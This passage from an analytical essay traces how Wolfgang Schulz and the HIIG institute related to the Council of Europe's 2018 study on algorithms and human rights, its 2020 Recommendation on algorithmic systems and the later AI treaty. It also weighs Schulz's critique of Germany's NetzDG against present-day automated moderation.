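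| Elections | Governments should ensure that free and fair elections remain possible | Close monitoring, possibly with experimental regulation (3) |
| Sector regulators | Governments should develop standards with them | Almost the same (7) |
| Automated removal of content | Platforms should tell users whether decisions are automated | No equivalent |

The most important demand to be lost is the one for full transparency of public systems. An impact assessment may reveal problems that disclosure would not, but the study does not require authorities to publish the results.

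The study has nine conclusions. The experts said that public bodies should support research (1), that the public should learn how algorithms work (4), and that new institutions should analyse different kinds of automated decisions (8). They held public bodies responsible for decisions they base on algorithms (2), and wanted them to watch for harmful effects, especially during elections (3), and to write standards with the regulators of banking, insurance and other sectors (7). They also wanted the technology to be certified and audited, with human rights considered from the design stage (5). Conclusion 6 repeats the ban on general monitoring obligations.

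It is hard to say how much of this came from Schulz. The catalogue of Delft University of Technology lists the study as Wagner, Schulz and colleagues (2018), *Algorithms and Human Rights*, but Schulz's second place probably reflects his office on the committee rather than his share of the writing. The names follow the committee's official list of members almost exactly, with Wagner moved to the front, and that list begins with the chair and vice-chair.

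### From the study to a treaty

Conclusion 9 was that the Council of Europe should continue its work and develop standards for governments. The Council's new expert committee, MSI-AUT, developed these standards in *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights*, a draft recommendation on "algorithmic systems". The committee finalised the draft on 4 November 2019, according to *Algorithmic accountability* by Access Now, an international digital rights organisation. Access Now welcomed the draft and urged governments to adopt it. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 8 April 2020 as Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1.

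The draft went well beyond the study. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2020) describes it as non-binding guidance on how states should legislate so that public bodies and companies address human rights when they design, develop and use algorithmic systems. In February 2017 Wagner had ruled out calls for regulating development, but by November 2019 a Council of Europe expert committee was advising states on how to regulate it.

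A Council of Europe leaflet on the 2020 Recommendation cites the study's finding that the growing use of algorithmic systems could affect all human rights. Schulz and the Slovenian official Tanja Kerševan-Smokvina sat on both MSI-NET and MSI-AUT.

The study's connection to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is looser. The Council of Europe opened this treaty for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. A separate Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated it, chaired by Thomas Schneider, who had been the Swiss member of MSI-NET. Unlike the study and the 2020 Recommendation, the treaty binds the states that ratify it. It needed five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states.

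Several of its rules resemble the study's conclusions. States must provide remedies, assess the risks of AI systems to human rights, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. The experts had written that automation should not take place where it is inappropriate from a human rights perspective. But these ideas were common by 2024, so the negotiators may have taken them from elsewhere.

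Like the study, the treaty also treats public bodies and companies differently. States must apply its rules to their own authorities and to companies acting for them, but may choose other measures to deal with risks from the rest of the private sector. In April 2026 the Council of Europe followed the treaty with a handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence, which offers guidance but creates no new obligations.

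## How research by Schulz and HIIG entered the debate

Only one link between Schulz's research and MSI-NET's texts is beyond doubt. The study cites an article by Schulz and Kevin Dankert, a colleague at the Hans-Bredow-Institut, for the point that people can notice when a rule should not apply. *‘Governance by Things’ as a challenge to regulation by law* (Schulz and Dankert, 2016) is mainly about the internet of things, meaning everyday objects with sensors and software, and discusses this point in only a few paragraphs.

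### The argument about tacit knowledge

The article starts from the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig's idea that "code is law", because software controls what people can do online. Drivers can break a seat belt law and risk a fine, but a smart car could be made not to start until the belt is fastened. Schulz and Dankert also describe a change at Upwork, a platform for freelancers, which stopped some users from entering a wage below four dollars. The change took effect at once, whereas Germany had argued for years before it introduced a minimum wage. It also pushed some low-skilled workers out of the market. Smart objects would bring private rules of this kind into homes and streets.

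The authors then ask what goes missing when software takes over the work of law. Their argument has five steps:

1. Applying a legal rule to a case also develops the rule, because somebody has to work out what its words mean for these particular facts.
2. People do this partly with tacit knowledge, which they cannot put into words, and with tacit norms, which they follow without noticing.
3. Algorithms use only explicit knowledge, meaning what somebody has managed to spell out.
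4. Nobody has fully spelled out concepts such as fairness or good faith.
5. Algorithms therefore cannot judge well when to refine a rule or ignore it.

The second step comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. The example given for the last step is self-driving cars, which in test drives kept to the traffic rules "slavishly" and could not tell when breaking one was reasonable.

They conclude that software cannot replace law, but that lawmakers should use it through "second-order regulation", which places legal limits on the people who design smart products. For instance, some drone makers already programmed their drones to stay away from airports. A law could define the no-fly zones and require every manufacturer to include them.

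The third step is weak because a program that learns from examples can pick up patterns that nobody has written down and that its developers often cannot state afterwards, much like tacit knowledge. The paper partly addresses this problem by noting that self-driving cars had already disproved an earlier prediction that driving was too complex to automate. The first step is stronger. Courts keep the law in line with social change by arguing over what it means in new cases, and a machine that predicted their rulings perfectly would not be taking part in that argument.

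### How the citation reached the study

The article came out on 30 June 2016, but Wagner's first draft of the study, dated 12 September, does not cite it. That draft already made a similar point, taken from Sarah Spiekermann's work, that human and algorithmic decisions are fundamentally different and that discretion often gets lost in automation. The passage on tacit knowledge first appears in Wagner's second draft of 20 February 2017 and reached the final version almost unchanged. The committee had met only once in between.

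Neither draft records who suggested the article. Schulz is the obvious candidate, but Wagner or one of the members helping him could easily have found it. The article provided a reason for a claim already in the study.

The study also makes the article sound stronger than it is by referring to "evidence" that human decision-making is special. Schulz and Dankert present a theoretical argument and no new data. The final version adds a second reference, to a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. That paper is about the mental shortcuts that lead people into systematic errors, so it shows human judgement to be special for its flaws.

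The article is one of 78 works in the Council of Europe study's bibliography, and the only one by Schulz. Among the other committee members, Wagner wrote or co-wrote three of the works and Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon co-wrote two.

HIIG's own contribution is harder to determine. It publishes *Internet Policy Review*, the journal in which the article appeared, and it advertised the article on its website in *Governance by Internet of Things* (2016). But both authors signed as members of the Hans-Bredow-Institut. The study cites one other article from the journal to support its statement that the European evidence on filter bubbles is mixed, but Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam carried out that research, not HIIG.

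In a footnote to the first draft, Wagner credits a written submission from Markus Oermann of the University of Hamburg for a proposal on professional ethics or licences for data engineers, like those for doctors and architects. Oermann had co-written a 2014 HIIG discussion paper, from which Schulz and Dankert took their model of how law, social norms, contracts and code influence behaviour. He had therefore contributed to the study before it cited Schulz.

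Wagner's first draft distinguishes "first order rules", which determine how an algorithm processes data, from "second order rules", which correct its outputs. Despite the similar wording, this distinction does not appear to come from Schulz and Dankert. Their second-order regulation meant laws that bind designers, and Wagner cites his own work for the distinction.

### The conference of October 2017

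HIIG and the Hans-Bredow-Institut hosted a conference on algorithmic decisions and human rights for a worldwide network of internet research centres on 12 and 13 October 2017. The conference came too late to have had much influence on the study. MSI-NET had held its last meeting three weeks earlier, although some editing continued after that, since one of the study's footnotes cites a web page last visited on 6 October.

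Schulz and Polster (2018), in *Algorithmic decision making and human rights*, drew six observations from the discussions. They found that automation often exposes existing problems, because somebody has to spell out how to make a decision that people used to make by habit. They also stressed social and economic context, such as whether a user has a financial reason to depart from a system's advice. They warned that the way people talk about "AI" affects the rules and institutions they design for it.

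Two observations concerned the technology. The first was that AI systems generalise, which can conflict with diversity. Douglas Eck, a researcher at Google, showed how a program that learns to draw cats may treat whiskers as symmetrical and "correct" a cat that has more on one side. This is harmless in a drawing, but the same kind of error in a benefits office could harm people who do not fit the pattern. The second was that AI systems work with probabilities. Ulrike Klinger of the University of Zurich presented research on automated accounts in the 2017 German election, where the detection software could only estimate how likely an account was to be a bot.

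Schulz and Polster's remaining observation, that having "a human in the loop" can be a mere formality, bears most directly on the study. Their example was the Polish job-centre software that Jędrzej Niklas had examined and that the study also discusses. The software's result was formally just a suggestion, but job centres followed it in the vast majority of cases. The example supports the study's warning about rubber-stamping, but the study did not get it from HIIG. Wagner's first draft had cited Niklas's report on the software a year before the conference.

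After the Recommendation was adopted, the influence ran mostly the other way, with HIIG using the Council of Europe's text to inform its own readers. HIIG's web dossier *Algorithmic decisions and human rights* collects the conference article, a piece on the Polish job centres and others on subjects from autonomous cars to social robots. It also presents the "new guidelines on internet intermediaries" as an example of Schulz's expertise.

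### Schulz against the Network Enforcement Act

While MSI-NET was drafting, Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG. Social networks with more than two million users had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful posts generally within seven days. Companies that systematically failed to do so could be fined up to €50 million. The EU's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced the law.

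Schulz opposed the law from the start. HIIG's list of 2017 publications includes his comments on the draft and an article arguing that it endangered freedom of communication. The Recommendation's warnings against very short deadlines and disproportionate fines closely match this criticism. Schulz may well have influenced them, but many other experts and activists had the same objections to the law, so the similarity does not show that the warnings came from him.

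The Recommendation's influence on Schulz is easier to establish. In *Regulating Intermediaries to Protect Privacy Online*, a HIIG discussion paper, Schulz (2018) used it as the basis for alternatives to the NetzDG. He developed the case in *Roles and Responsibilities of Information Intermediaries* (2019), an essay for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford. There he called the Council of Europe's standards the most comprehensive European attempt at a human rights framework for intermediaries, apart from the work of a UN special rapporteur. He had chaired the committee that drafted the standards, so his assessment is not independent.

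The essay's central argument is that a law that causes companies to delete many lawful posts is hard to justify as proportionate under Article 10. Whether a post is lawful often depends on context. Schulz's example is a selfie that a Syrian refugee took with Angela Merkel, which right-wing groups used to accuse him falsely of terrorism. Platforms removed some of the posts calling him a terrorist, but they also removed posts that mentioned the lie to criticise it.

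According to Schulz, the NetzDG made such mistakes likely because companies had little time and could face heavy fines. They also saw only the information on their own platform and, unlike a court, could not take evidence from both sides. In addition, they relied heavily on automated systems, which could not reliably detect irony. Schulz wanted immediate removal only in severe cases, such as false allegations that might set off mob violence. For other posts, he wanted a procedure that left room for context, with human moderators and, where necessary, fact-checkers or a hearing for the people involved.

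He admitted that the evidence for excessive deletion was thin. In the first half of 2018, Twitter reported 264,818 complaints under the NetzDG and YouTube 214,827, but Facebook reported only 886. Facebook had made it harder to complain under the law than under its own rules, and its NetzDG reports left out posts it deleted under those rules. The numbers also did not show how many of the deleted posts were lawful. The argument therefore rested on incentives and on the mistakes that machines and moderators could be expected to make.

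### If machines can judge context

The Recommendation's call for human review also depends on the state of technology, since paragraph 2.3.5 bases it on the "current limited ability of automated means to assess context". The word "current" implies that this reason could stop applying if automated tools improve.

The filters of 2017 mostly matched known images or looked for suspicious words. From the text of a post, language models can now explain a joke, recognise satire and tell an insult from a quotation of that insult in an article about racism. They still make mistakes, and so do people, but the study's claim that algorithms cannot detect irony is out of date. A language model could probably have distinguished many of the posts attacking Merkel's visitor from those defending him.

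This weakens Schulz's case against short deadlines. If software can classify most posts correctly in seconds, a company can meet a 24-hour limit without deleting every doubtful post. By his own reasoning, a law like the NetzDG would be a more proportionate restriction than it was in 2018, at least for posts whose illegality is clear from the words and pictures.

Defamation is different because judging it can require evidence from outside the post. If somebody writes that a local builder took a deposit and disappeared, even the most skilled reader can't tell from the post whether it is a fair warning or a malicious lie. The platform needs the contract, the bank record or the builder's reply. Schulz noted that platforms had more trouble with insult, slander and defamation than with incitement to hatred, probably for this reason. His proposal to hear both sides is equally useful however good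 the model is.

The financial incentive also remains, because the NetzDG had no fines for deleting lawful posts. A company in that position can set a model to remove any post with, say, at least a 20 per cent chance of being illegal. Even if the model's estimates were perfectly accurate, most of the posts near that threshold would be lawful.

At YouTube's scale, even a model that judged 95 per cent of complaints correctly would have made about 10,700 mistakes in the first half of 2018. The accuracy figure also doesn't show what kind of mistakes these would be. For freedom of expression, the important numbers are how many lawful posts platforms remove and how many of those they restore after a complaint.

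Human review is not necessarily better than automated review. The Council of Europe study reported that moderators often worked under great time pressure with minimal instructions. The Recommendation tries to address this by calling on companies to give staff enough time to assess content, and access to legal advice where they need it (extracts in IP-Watch, 2018). A moderator who has ten seconds per post may well do worse than a model, and one who only confirms the model's answer adds nothing, as in the Polish job centres. Human reviewers are probably most useful in appeals, where they can look at new evidence and overrule the first decision.

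### Later work and Google's money

HIIG has continued to work on the problem of nominal human control. It lists a 2025 conference paper by Theresa Züger and colleagues, including Schulz, on what influences the role of people in automated decisions about consumer credit. The paper returns to a subject that the study had largely dropped after its first draft. A 2022 publication deals with meaningful explanations of automated decisions when the system itself is hard to explain. The study had called for such explanations without showing how to provide them.

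Matthias Kettemann, the rapporteur for the Recommendation, co-wrote both. He later led research groups at HIIG and the Hans-Bredow-Institut, and in 2019 he and Schulz edited a collection of papers on the NetzDG with Amélie Heldt. They have since written together about Facebook's internal rules and the drafts of the Digital Services Act, and in 2026 they published the newspaper article "Das ist keine Zensur!" ("This is not censorship!"). All this came after MSI-NET. It may show that the committee started a lasting partnership, but it is not evidence that HIIG shaped the text Kettemann drafted in Frankfurt.

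Google's funding of HIIG raises a fair question about independence. In 2011 the company promised €4.5 million over three years to set up the institute, and the founders said Google would have no influence on the research. Five years later Schulz, one of HIIG's directors, was chairing MSI-NET, a committee on the duties of companies like Google. The committee's participant lists should have disclosed this connection, even if many of those present knew about it, but they gave only his posts in Hamburg.

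The texts show little sign that the money mattered. Limited liability suited Google, but it was already EU law, and EDRi, which often campaigns against the company, welcomed the Recommendation that reaffirmed it. Under the Recommendation, platforms should also carry out impact assessments, provide complaint systems and give information about their algorithms. Schulz's criticism of the NetzDG also suited Google, which owns YouTube, but in the same essay he called on platforms to open their data to outside researchers and explain how they select content. He also wanted journalists to scrutinise the platforms' "opaque business models".
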